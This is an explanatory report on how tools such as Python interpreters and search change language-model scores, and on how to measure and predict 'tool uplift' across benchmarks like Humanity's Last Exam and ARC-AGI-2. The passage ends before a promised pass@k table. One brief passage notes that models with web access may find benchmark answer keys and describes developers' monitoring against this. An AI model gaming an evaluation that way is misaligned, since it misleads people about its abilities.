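# How tools change what language models can do, and whether the gain can be predicted

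## How a language model uses tools

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, and usually then on instructions, solved problems and graded answers. This training produces billions of numbers called weights. A tool is any outside program that the model can call and whose results it can read, such as a calculator, a Python interpreter, a search engine or a program that plans chemical reactions. With tools, a model sometimes solves problems it almost never solves alone, but in other cases it does no better, or does worse.

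### Tokens, the context window and the knowledge cutoff

Models read and write in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word. At each step, the model takes in all the tokens so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again. Many current models also use tokens to work through a problem at length before they answer, which developers call reasoning.

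The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once. It has to hold the question, the model's working, the answer and whatever the tools return. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for the model, which came out in September 2026. At most 922,000 of those tokens can be input and 128,000 output. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, in its own *GPT-6 Astra*, equates a million tokens to about 1,500 A4 pages. An agent that works for hours on a large code base can still fill the window.

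A language model's weights do not change while people use it, so its knowledge stops where its training data stopped. GPT-6 Astra's cutoff is April 30, 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has a cutoff in May 2026, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. A model can get information about later events, or facts too obscure for its weights to have retained, only through its context.

### One tool call, step by step

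Suppose a user asks for the product of 4,817,203,965 and 7,306,518,249. The answer has 20 digits. Long multiplication on paper takes a hundred one-digit products and then a column of additions with carries. A model working alone must either write all of that out as tokens or jump straight to the answer, in which case it has to write the left-hand digits first although they depend on carries from the right. One slip anywhere spoils the result. With a Python interpreter, the same task goes like this:

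1. The harness, which is the software around the model, puts a description of the tool into the context. One such prompt, reproduced in *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (2026), offers the model the chance to "selectively write executable Python code", which an outside sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) will run.
2. The model writes a call, token by token, like any other text: `print(4817203965 * 7306518249)`, and then a marker that the code is complete.
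3. The harness detects the marker, pauses the model and passes the code to the interpreter.
4. The interpreter returns 35196988679427657285, and the harness inserts that number into the context after the call.
5. The model resumes. The 20 digits are now part of the text in front of it, and it only has to copy them.

OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, states that the developer's own application executes the tool, so the model itself never runs anything. This is true even for a newer kind of call in which the model keeps reasoning while a slow tool finishes.

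In *ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a system built at ByteDance, the harness returns error messages as well as results, so the model can correct its code and try again. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop formally. The state is (x, H, E), where x is the problem, H the history so far and E the condition of the sandbox. The model takes an action a, which is either reasoning or code. If it is code, the sandbox returns an observation o, and the new state is (x, H + a + o, E′), where E′ is the sandbox's updated condition. The sandbox in this paper keeps its variables between calls, so the model can build on an earlier computation without repeating it. Working without tools is the special case in which code actions are not allowed.

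### What different tools supply

Some tools, such as calculators, Python interpreters and computer algebra systems, do exact computation. A model could in principle do much of the same work in text, but slowly and with mistakes.

Other tools check a model's work automatically. A test suite runs code and reports which tests fail, and a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. The model still has to write the code or proof, but it gets a reliable result that it can use to discard bad attempts. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's models took 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it in a form that a computer can check.

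Search engines, databases and calendars supply information. A model can't work out today's date by reasoning, for example, but it can get the date from a calendar tool that takes no input. A model can also act through specialized software or laboratory equipment, as when a chemistry agent sends a target molecule to a reaction planner.

This sorts tools by function, and one program can serve several functions. A Python interpreter can compute a product or test whether a proposed answer satisfies an equation, but it tests only what the model specifies. Cheng and colleagues give an example of this going wrong. A model was counting arrangements, treating symmetric ones as the same, with a formula that must yield a whole number. Its working in text gave 2420/32, or 75.625, so it clearly contained an error. The model then made a single call to Python, at the end, which repeated the faulty counts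 in code and rounded the result down. It answered 75, but the correct answer was 88.

### The harness, and why memory is not a tool

A harness gives the model its tools, runs the model's tool calls and controls what stays in the context. Many people call it a scaffold, but BlueDot Impact's *What is AI scaffolding* uses that word more broadly for ways of extending a model after training, including tools, loops in which the model prompts itself, and teams of models that divide up the work. A harness can be simple. *Coaxing quality output from generative AI* (2026), by the makers of the programming language Scala, describes one that is a shell script. It calls the model at set points, and ordinary code does every part of the job that needs no judgment.

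The harness manages the model's memory. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes an early and rather extreme case, a web-browsing system built at OpenAI. After every command, the harness cleared the model's context and gave it only a written summary of the question, the current page and a few other things.

Harnesses today usually let the context fill up and then compress it, a step called compaction. OpenAI admits in the launch announcement for its September model, *GPT-6 Astra*, that each compaction can lose details, such as why an attempted fix failed. Its coding harness, Codex, can therefore carry the model's notes from one context window to the next and keep earlier windows searchable.

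These memory methods add no computation, verdict or fact that the run did not already contain, so this report treats them separately from tools. *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models* (Mei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) also puts context management and tool use under separate headings. The two overlap somewhat, since a model that searches its own earlier context windows makes something very like a tool call. But better memory can raise a score even when the tools stay the same, so measuring what a tool contributed requires separating its effect from that of memory.

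### From browsing demonstrations to reinforcement learning

Nakano and colleagues had to train their model to browse, because GPT-3 could not produce commands in the right format. They fine-tuned it (continued its training) on about 6,000 recordings of people answering questions with the same text-only browser. Human judges preferred the best version's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, got tool use from a Google model, PaLM-540B, by prompting alone. Their prompts held three to six worked examples, each alternating a written thought, an action such as a Wikipedia search, and the observation that came back. This method scored 60.9% on verifying claims, against 56.3% for reasoning alone, but 27.4% against 29.4% on questions that combine several Wikipedia passages. Whether the alternation of thoughts and actions explains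 ReAct's gains is disputed. In tests on a text-based household game, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found that GPT models did better without it. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, had a small model generate its own training data. The model inserted trial calls to five tools into ordinary web text, and the researchers kept a call only if its result made the following words easier to predict by a set margin. The trained model then beat GPT-3, about 25 times its size, at completing factual statements.

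Since 2025, leading developers have taught tool use by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and receives a score for the outcome. *WebGPT* had already included a version of this method, and the survey *Augmented Language Models* (2023) covers several other early attempts. Developers have now applied it to models that already reasoned at length, and have trained them to call tools during that reasoning. OpenAI (2025) said it had trained o3 and o4-mini this way to judge when to use a tool as well as how. Tool use is now routine. The documentation for GPT-6 Astra lists web search, file search, a code interpreter, a command shell and control of a computer's screen among the supported tools. People use such models to repair and migrate software, fill in online forms, do research on the web and build spreadsheets.

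*ReTool* shows the training in its simplest form. Feng and colleagues first fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on worked solutions in which code had replaced the hand calculation. Then they gave it mathematics problems and a live sandbox for running code. A correct final answer earned +1 and anything else −1, and after each batch the training algorithm adjusted the weights to make the choices that led to correct answers more likely. The model got no reward for calling the tool or for writing code that ran. The researchers also excluded the interpreter's output from the training signal, so that the model would learn to write calls without learning to imitate that output.

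After 400 training steps, the model scored 67.0% on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition whose answers are whole numbers, averaged over 32 repetitions. The same base model, trained by reinforcement learning on text alone for 1,080 steps, reached 40.0%. By the end of its training, the model with the interpreter used code on nearly 98% of questions, and its responses had shrunk from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000. The 27-point gap reflects differences in training as well as access to the interpreter. The version that had seen only the worked solutions scored 40.9% with the same interpreter, so most of the gain came with practice.

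Giving a model a tool without training it to use the tool can lower its accuracy. Cheng and colleagues offered a Python tool to Qwen3-30B-Thinking, a strong reasoning model from Alibaba, before giving it any extra training. The model made almost no calls, and its accuracy on a set of hard competition problems fell from 66.0% to 58.0%. Since it hardly used the tool, the drop probably came from the changed prompt. They then trained the model, first on examples that mixed tool use with plain reasoning and then with reinforcement learning, and it reached 99.2% on the 2025 AIME.

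### Benchmarks with and without tools

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Humanity's Last Exam, for instance, has 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge, and developers often run it twice. The first four rows below come from a table in R&D World (2026), which compiled them from the developers' documents. The last three are Anthropic's figures, as quoted by the software company Vellum.

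| Model | No tools (%) | With tools (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4 | 52.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8 | 57.9 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0 | 64.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6 | 63.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8 | 63.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9 | 65.0 |

Every model gains between 4.1 and 10.8 percentage points with tools, and the stronger models mostly gain less. The ranking also differs slightly between the two columns. Mythos 5 scores 2.2 points higher than Mythos Preview without tools and 0.2 points lower with them, though the 0.2-point difference could easily be noise.

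The no-tools score depends on what the model has stored in its weights and what it can work out in text. The with-tools score is closer to what a user gets, but it also depends on the search engine, the harness and the length of the run. According to a summary of Mythos Preview's test on *Humanity's Last Exam*, "with tools" meant web search, page fetching, code execution, and compaction every 50,000 tokens, up to a total of three million tokens. Some of the model's 7.9-point gain may therefore come from compaction, which is a form of memory management.

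A tool can also change what a test measures. OpenAI reported that o4-mini got 99.5% on the 2025 AIME with a Python interpreter, but warned against comparing this with the scores of models that had no tools, because a computer makes the exam easier. With web access, a model may also find the answer key. OpenAI blocked sites where it had seen this happen, had a second model read every attempt, and counted suspicious attempts as wrong. Anthropic took similar precautions with Mythos Preview.

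A no-tools score would make little sense for benchmarks that ask a model to operate a computer or find facts on the web. In other cases, the developer leaves the score out. For example, OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra lists 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools and no score without them.

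## What tool uplift is and when it counts as nonlinear

Tool uplift is a model's score on a task with a stated set of tools minus its score on the same task without them. Measuring it takes two runs, which should differ only in the tools. The weights, tasks, grading and number of attempts should stay the same, and the token budget and the way the harness handles memory should stay as close to the same as possible. Published comparisons, including the one for Mythos Preview, often don't meet these conditions.

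Let p₀ be the unaided score and p₁ the tool-assisted score. The simplest measure of uplift is the difference p₁ − p₀, in percentage points. Another measure is the ratio p₁/p₀. Statisticians often prefer a difference in log-odds, where the log-odds of a success rate p are ln(p/(1 − p)). Log-odds are 0 at 50%, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%, so a gain of one percentage point counts for more near 0% or 100% than near 50%. A rise from 90% to 99% is a gain of 2.4 in log-odds, the same as a rise from 10% to 55%.

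### A Python session for ARC-AGI-2

The choice of measure can change which model seems to gain most. An experiment from early 2026 used ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles described in *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually two to five, and an unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to crop the picture to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects and fit them into holes of the same shape. The puzzles need no specialist knowledge, and in testing at least two members of the public solved each one.

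Dibya Chakravorty, Debsankha Manik and Bernhard Altaner gave several models a Python session for these puzzles and posted the results in February 2026. The baseline is the same model reasoning in text alone. Their May 2026 talk, *Do LLMs have fluid intelligence?*, includes a sample run in which the example grids and the test grid are already loaded in the interpreter. The model guesses that the rule is a reflection, writes a function to apply it, and checks whether the function turns the first example input into the first example output. The check fails with a Python error, so the model tries a rule in which objects fall. This time the check passes, and the model submits that function.

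| Model | Unaided (%) | With Python (%) | Points | Ratio | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.11 | 26.38 | +20.3 | 4.3 | +1.71 |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 3.06 | 10.56 | +7.5 | 3.5 | +1.32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 59.81 | 73.36 | +13.6 | 1.2 | +0.62 |

GPT-5.2 gains almost twice as many percentage points as MiniMax M2.1, but less than half as much in log-odds. The ratio of success rates also puts MiniMax ahead, but comparing failure rates reverses the order. GPT-5.2's failure rate fell by a third, from 40.2% to 26.6%, while MiniMax's fell by 8%, from 96.9% to 89.4%. Log-odds rank the two models the same way in either case, because swapping successes for failures only changes the sign of the gain.

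The right scale depends on what the number is for. Percentage points suit someone deciding whether to pay for a tool, because they show how many more tasks get done. Log-odds are better for comparing models that start from very different scores. They also work near the ceiling. On ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize's *Results* page now lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8%, so a tool could add at most 4.2 points. A rise to 98% would still be a gain of 0.76 in log-odds, more than GPT-5.2 gained from Python.

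Log-odds are very sensitive to small scores, and Chollet and colleagues treat anything below 5% on this benchmark as noise. MiniMax's unaided score of 3.06% is in that range. If its true unaided rate were 5%, its gain would be 0.81 instead of 1.32, and if it were 1.5%, the gain would be 2.05. The gain in the log-odds of an average score can also be much smaller than the gain on each task. Suppose a tool adds exactly 1 to the log-odds of every task. If the model had a 50% chance on each task, its score would rise from 50% to 73%. If it had a 99.9% chance on half the tasks and a 0.1% chance on the other half, its score would also start at 50% but would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points.

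The measured uplift also depends on the whole set-up. In Chakravorty and colleagues' first tests, GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights OpenAI has published, made invalid tool calls and seemed far weaker than it was. They found that standard software for running the model was misformatting its messages, and patched it. The company Symbolica built a separate Python agent, and its post *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) reports gains of 10 points for GPT-5.2 and 20 for Claude Opus 4.5. The GPT-5.2 gain is in the same direction as the 13.6 points above, but it was measured with a different harness.

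People who call uplift nonlinear can mean that it varies from model to model, that it stays small until the model does each step of a task reliably enough, or that tools let a model solve tasks it almost never solved without them. These claims need different evidence.

### Uplift that depends on the model

If a tool added the same amount to every model's score, we could measure that uplift once and add it to any unaided score to predict the tool-assisted one. Statisticians call a departure from this pattern an interaction. Testing for one requires at least four scores, from two models each tested with and without the tool.

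| | No tool | Python session |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.1 | p₀₀ = 3.06% | p₀₁ = 10.56% |
| GPT-5.2 | p₁₀ = 59.81% | p₁₁ = 73.36% |

Medical trials that test two treatments at once have the same layout. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* defines the interaction in points as p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀. Here it is 6.05 points, so GPT-5.2 benefits more than MiniMax on this scale. In odds, the interaction is GPT-5.2's odds ratio divided by MiniMax's, which is 1.85/3.74, or 0.49. A value of 1 would mean no interaction, so GPT-5.2 benefits less when the gain is measured in odds.

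Both calculations are valid, and some interaction is almost guaranteed. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* notes that when two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale or both. A claim that stronger models gain more from tools therefore means little without a stated scale.

If a factor raises the outcome in one group and lowers it in another, that pattern doesn't depend on the scale, because no change of scale can turn a loss into a gain. *Anterior Modifiers in the Emergence of Neurodevelopmental Disorders (AMEND)*, a psychiatry review, singles out this case. The Qwen model that Cheng and colleagues tested lost eight points when they offered it Python without training it to use the tool. That result would fit the pattern if another model gained from Python on the same problems.

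GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax M2.1 are a more useful comparison for prediction because their scores were only three points apart without tools. With Python, they were almost 16 points apart. GPT-OSS gained more on all three scales, although its lead in ratio and log-odds would disappear if MiniMax's true unaided rate were 2%. So two models can score about equally badly without a tool and gain quite different amounts from it, perhaps because one handles tool calls better.

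### Long tasks and the reliability of each step

Suppose a task has 20 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of such tasks. If a tool raises its accuracy to 99% per step, it finishes 82%. A nine-point gain in accuracy per step thus raises the completion rate by 70 points.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around and ask how long a task a model can manage. If each step succeeds with probability p, then t steps succeed with probability pᵗ, and the length at which success falls to some level s is

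H = ln(s)/ln(p).

For a success rate of 50%, the manageable task length H is about 7 steps when each step is 90% reliable, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Each tenfold cut in the error rate per step makes the manageable task roughly ten times longer.

The same formula offers a simple explanation for why a tool might help one model and not another. Suppose the tool halves every model's error rate per step.

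| Error per step (%) | 20-step success (%) | Uplift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 → 20 | 0.004 → 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 20 → 10 | 1.2 → 12.2 | 11.0 |
| 10 → 5 | 12.2 → 35.8 | 23.7 |
| 5 → 2.5 | 35.8 → 60.3 | 24.4 |
| 2 → 1 | 66.8 → 81.8 | 15.0 |

A tool adds almost nothing to a weak model, a lot to a middling one, and less to a very good one, which has few failures left to fix. The gain changes smoothly with model ability, though it looks like a jump at a coarse scale and people often describe it as a threshold. Where the gain rises depends on the length of the task. A model that is 99% reliable on each step completes a 200-step task only 13% of the time.

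The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable, that mistakes are independent, and that the model never repairs one. Sinha and colleagues tested how well these assumptions hold. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B, answering without written reasoning, was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

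Accuracy declined partly because the context grew longer and partly because of the earlier mistakes. The more wrong totals the researchers planted in earlier turns, the less accurate the later turns were. Models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect. The simple formula therefore overestimates the accuracy of a model whose errors lead to more errors, and underestimates that of a model that notices and fixes its errors.

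A tool can affect both. A calculator keeps wrong totals out of the context, and a checker lets the model retry a failed step. If a model succeeds at a step 90% of the time, and a checker catches every failure and allows one independent retry, the step succeeds 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the time. That increase alone would account for the rise from 12% to 82%. Real retries are less independent, because a model that misunderstands a step will often misunderstand it again.

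### Tasks that go from almost never to sometimes

A tool may also let a model do tasks it could not do before. This resembles emergence. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. With tools, the model stays the same size and the ability appears because of something outside it.

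An average score doesn't show whether a tool lets a model solve new puzzles or improves its chances on each one. GPT-OSS-120B's rise from 6% to 26% might mean that it can now reliably solve another fifth of the puzzles, which it could never solve before, or that its chance on a typical puzzle went from one in sixteen to one in four. Telling which is true requires many attempts at each puzzle, with and without the tool.

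Saying that a model "never" solves a problem without a tool also requires care. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, which equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ for independent attempts with success rate p. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a pass@10 of 1% and a pass@1000 of 63%. Twenty failures in a row don't prove inability, because a model with a true success rate as high as 14% would still produce such a run one time in twenty. If a tool takes a model from 0 in 20 to 15 in 20, the uplift is large, but these results don't show that the problem was out of reach before.

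An unaided model can only guess at today's date or an unpublished measurement. Calculations are harder to classify because a model could in principle write out every step. However, there is a formal proof that tools widen what a model can do within a limited number of tokens.

### What the tool does alone

Uplift measures how much better the model does with the tool than without it, so it includes whatever the tool could have done without the model. If a short script that feeds each problem to the tool would have scored almost as well, the model contributed little, even if the uplift is large.

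One example is AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*. It pairs a language model with a symbolic engine that applies fixed rules to a diagram until it can deduce nothing more. The language model then suggests something to add, such as a new point, and the engine starts again. Together they solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to *Newclid* (2024), which presents a replacement for the software, the engine alone solved 14, so the specially trained language model added 11. With GPT-4 making the suggestions instead, the total was 15, one more than the engine alone.

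Even 11 may overstate AlphaGeometry's lead. Trinh and colleagues also tested Wu's method, an algebraic technique from the 1970s that turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations, and reported that it solved ten. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, tried it again with different software and solved 15, even though the software couldn't express four of the problems. They then ran it alongside AlphaGeometry's engine on a laptop, with five minutes per problem and no language model, and solved 21. AlphaGeometry solved four more than that, so its measured lead depends on how much effort goes into the tool-alone baseline.

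Research on people working with AI has terms for this distinction. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) calls it augmentation when the pair outperforms the human alone, and synergy when it outperforms both the human alone and the AI alone. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) pooled 1,955 results and found that people with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results where the AI was also tested alone, the pair scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever of the two did better alone. Tool uplift, as usually reported, measures augmentation. The corresponding measure of synergy is p₁ minus the higher of the model's and the tool's scores alone.

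For ARC-AGI-2 the correction is probably small. A Python interpreter does nothing without a program, so a fair stand-in for it is software that automatically searches through possible rules. Chollet and colleagues tested such a program, Icecuber, which won the first ARC competition in 2020. It scored 17% on the original puzzles and 1.6% on ARC-AGI-2, whose designers chose puzzles that resist brute-force search. A newer search program might score higher, but it would have to score much higher to explain GPT-OSS's 20 points.

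### Whether the scoring creates the jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many sudden gains in ability come from how researchers grade answers. They were writing about larger models, but their argument also applies directly to tools.

As a model grows, its chance p of getting each token right rises smoothly. If an answer has L tokens and the grader accepts only a perfect answer, accuracy is about pᴸ, the same formula as for a chain of steps. It stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. If the grader instead counts wrong tokens, the expected number for the same models is about L(1 − p), which falls steadily.

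The researchers checked this on GPT-3 models of different sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match accuracy appeared to jump as the models grew, but counting the wrong tokens in the same outputs showed smooth improvement. Testing on more problems also showed that the small models, which had seemed to score zero, were above chance by a margin the original tests were too small to detect. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed sudden abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods, exact match and multiple choice.

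ARC-AGI-2 is vulnerable to the same objection, because an answer must match the correct grid in every cell, and the largest grids have 900 cells. If a model that knew the rule filled in each cell correctly 99% of the time, it would complete such a grid about once in 8,500 attempts. At 99.9%, it would succeed 41% of the time. A Python function that encodes the right rule fills in the grid without slips, so some of the measured uplift may come from avoiding these errors. Chakravorty and colleagues instead attribute the uplift to running code, which lets the model discard bad guesses early and think again. Publishing the share of correct cells alongside the share of solved puzzles would help to distinguish these explanations.

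Some researchers dispute that scoring explains every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two multiple-choice exams at points during their training, and replaced right-or-wrong grading with the probability models gave the correct option. Performance was still flat until the model's general prediction error fell below a certain point, and then it climbed. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to screen for sudden gains. A set of four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall below the formula's cut-off, though most people would call the step from 20% to 90% a jump.

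Another, more practical reply is that completing the whole task is often what matters. A program with one wrong line may not run, and a chemical synthesis with one impossible step yields no product, so for a user the jump is real even if pᴸ explains it completely. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related point that choosing a metric is partly choosing what counts as mastering a task.

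But the objection does affect what one can expect to predict. If a tool gradually improves each step and the score jumps only because of the grading, one can predict the jump by measuring the steps, but not from final scores alone. A jump that remains when answers get partial credit is harder to predict. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a sudden gain persists with other metrics, subsets of tasks and prompts, and whether anyone can identify the mechanism behind it. Tools make the last check unusually easy, because an experimenter can remove the tool or corrupt its output and see how the score changes.

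### Uplift as extra training

Points on a mathematics test and points on a quiz are not comparable, whatever the scale. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common measure, the compute-equivalent gain, which is based on how much extra training would improve the score as much as the tool does. To calculate it, one records the score of a model trained with an amount of computation C when it has the tool, then estimates C′, the computation needed to train a model that reaches the same score without the tool. The gain is C′/C. A value of 5 means that the tool raised the score on this benchmark as much as using five times the training computation would have.

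The researchers used only published results, looking for cases in which a small model with an improvement beat a larger one without it. In such cases, the ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller one's is a lower bound on the gain. Toolformer, a small model that Schick and colleagues taught to use five tools, took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations to train, and GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³. Toolformer beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, so the gain on those tests was more than 20. The gain was more than 7 on question answering, but about 1 on translation, meaning no benefit, even though one of the five tools was a translator. Teaching the model to use the tools took about 0.1% as much compute as the original training.

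A system that looks up similar passages in a text database did as well on one set of Wikipedia articles as a model given 43 times as much training, but it gained almost nothing on two other tests. For WebGPT, OpenAI's browsing system, the paper reports a gain equal to about 13 times as much training on one test and more than 220 times on another. Neither figure measures the effect of the browser alone. The first compares browsing models trained on more or fewer human demonstrations, and the second includes the effect of another technique, in which the model writes several answers and a separate model picks the best.

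Davidson and colleagues say they have little confidence in any single estimate. Toolformer and GPT-3 come from different model families, for example, and researchers may have chosen benchmarks that favored their own methods. The gain can also change with the size of the model, which is another instance of the interaction problem. Small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools at all. Davidson and colleagues still think the estimates are informative taken together, and use them to argue for safety margins when developers test models for dangerous abilities.

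A high value can also mean that extra training is a poor way to improve on that benchmark, or even that it doesn't help at all. If unaided models level off at 30% however much training they get, and a model with a tool scores 60%, then no C′ exists and the ratio has no finite value. This happens whenever the tool supplies information that no training could contain, such as today's date or the result of an experiment run this morning. A lower bound doesn't distinguish these cases from ones where more training would help. On a quiz about today's date, a small model with a calendar would beat GPT-3, and its gain would be reported as "more than 20". The gain on a history quiz might be reported the same way, even though a bigger training run could close that gap.

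## Exact computation and automatic checking

Code execution raises language models' scores even when the Python interpreter has no internet access and so can't supply news or laboratory results. It helps partly because it makes long exact computations easy, and partly because it can test candidate answers, so a model can try many times and keep only the answers that pass.

### Solutions a text-only model almost never writes

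Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, give a formal proof that tools expand what a model can do. They start from the model's support, the set of outputs that it has any chance of producing for a prompt x:

supp(p) = {y : p(y|x) > 0}

A model's support is the set of outputs it has a nonzero probability of producing. An output y is the complete text of an attempt, including anything a tool returns. The support limits reinforcement learning, because it rewards outputs the model has produced. If the model never produces a correct solution, there is nothing to reward. Training can make outputs inside the support more or less likely, but it can't add new ones. Lin and Xu take this limit from a theorem by Wu and colleagues, who call it the "invisible leash".

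In practice, a language model gives every token at least a minute probability, so nearly any text is in its support. Lin and Xu therefore use the empirical support, which leaves out everything less likely than a threshold ε:

supp_ε(p) = {y : p(y|x) ≥ ε}

Their theorem states that, for some ε and some family of problems, a model's empirical support with a tool includes all of its empirical support without the tool, plus something more. The first half of the proof is short, because a model with a tool can do whatever it did before by never calling the tool.

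The second half uses a random oracle, an idealised device from cryptography. For each new input, the oracle returns a random string of m bits, and it returns the same string whenever that input comes back. Suppose a problem asks for the oracle's output on x. A model that can call the oracle reads off the string and copies it. A text-only model has to guess, and it guesses right with probability 2⁻ᵐ. If y* is a correct solution, then

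q(y*|x) = p(y*|x) × 2⁻ᵐ,

where q is the text-only model and p the model with the tool. Say the model with the tool writes y* half the time and ε is one in a thousand. Nine bits are then enough to push the text-only model below the threshold, because 0.5 × 2⁻⁹ is just under 0.001. With 20 bits, it would succeed about once in two million attempts.

This second half is sound, but it applies better to a calendar or a laboratory instrument than to Python. A model cannot work out by reasoning what a random oracle will return. It could, however, compute the hash function SHA-256, which Lin and Xu offer as a practical counterpart, because the algorithm is published and a model could follow it in text, one bit operation at a time. The obstacle is the length of the working, which the theorem does not take into account.

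The first half of the proof has a gap. It shows that a model with a tool could ignore the tool, and so keeps some chance of writing each of its old solutions, but the theorem needs that chance to stay above ε. Suppose a text-only model finds a certain solution 1.5 times per thousand attempts. If it uses code in half its attempts once it has an interpreter, that rate drops to 0.75 per thousand, which is below ε, and the solution is no longer in the empirical support.

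Real models do lose old abilities this way. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model only on solutions that used Python, then tested it without Python. Its accuracy on BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems, fell from 54.3% before the training to 34.1% after. It still wrote programs, made up their output, and often ran out of tokens. Adding text-only solutions to the training data raised the score to 49.0%.

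Even if the gap were repaired, the theorem would prove only that a tool helps on some problems. It would not establish how large the gain is on ordinary tasks.

### When the working does not fit

Lin and Xu's second argument is about length, and it applies directly to Python. They define the token cost of an attempt as the total number of tokens in the prompt, the model's own writing, and the tool's inputs and outputs. This total must stay within a budget B. Two attempts count as the same strategy if they solve the problem with the same core algorithm. A strategy belongs to the model's feasible support under budget B if the model has some chance of writing at least one version of it with a token cost of at most B.

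Their simplest example is a check on every number up to ten million. In Python, this is a short loop:

`for i in range(10_000_000): check(i)`

A program that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens, including the definition of the check, and would need about the same for ten billion. To do the check in text, the model has to write out each case ("for n = 1, ...", "for n = 2, ..."). At ten tokens per number, that takes 100 million tokens, about 95 times the context window of GPT-6 Astra.

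The feasible support is a set of strategies, though, so a text-only model that can't carry out one strategy may be able to use another. For example, to count the positive whole numbers below ten million that are divisible by 3 or 5, a program can check every number. A person, or a model working in text, can add the number of multiples of 3 (3,333,333) to the number of multiples of 5 (1,999,999), then subtract the number of multiples of 15 (666,666), which were counted twice. Both methods give 4,666,666. The interpreter matters most when no such shortcut exists or the model doesn't find it.

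Lin and Xu also overstate the saving in some of their examples. They say that solving a system of 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns with one library call takes a constant number of tokens, which is right if the numbers are already in a file. If they arrive in the prompt, the million coefficients use tokens with or without Python. The interpreter still spares the model the elimination steps, which take roughly 300 million multiplications.

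The theorem they draw from this is that tools strictly enlarge the feasible support for any non-trivial class of algorithmic problems. The proof shows that for every token budget, there is some problem size beyond which only the model with the tool can carry out the strategy. The theorem as printed makes a stronger claim, that there is a single problem size at which the text-only model falls short whatever its budget. That can't be true, because a large enough budget covers any fixed size. At ten tokens per number, a budget of one million tokens runs out after 100,000 numbers, but a budget of 100 million covers all ten million.

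The theorem guarantees a gain only on problems that are large relative to the budget. School competitions such as the AIME use problems designed for a student to solve with pencil and paper in a few minutes, so experiments are needed to find out whether Python helps on them.

### Pass@k on competition problems

Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, by reinforcement learning on 10,000 mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. They then compared it with text-only Qwen3-8B, using 256 attempts per problem and at most 16,384 tokens per attempt. The test problems came from two years of the AIME and from Omni-MATH-512, the 512 hardest problems in a larger collection whose answers a program can grade. The figures below are pass@k in percent, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct.

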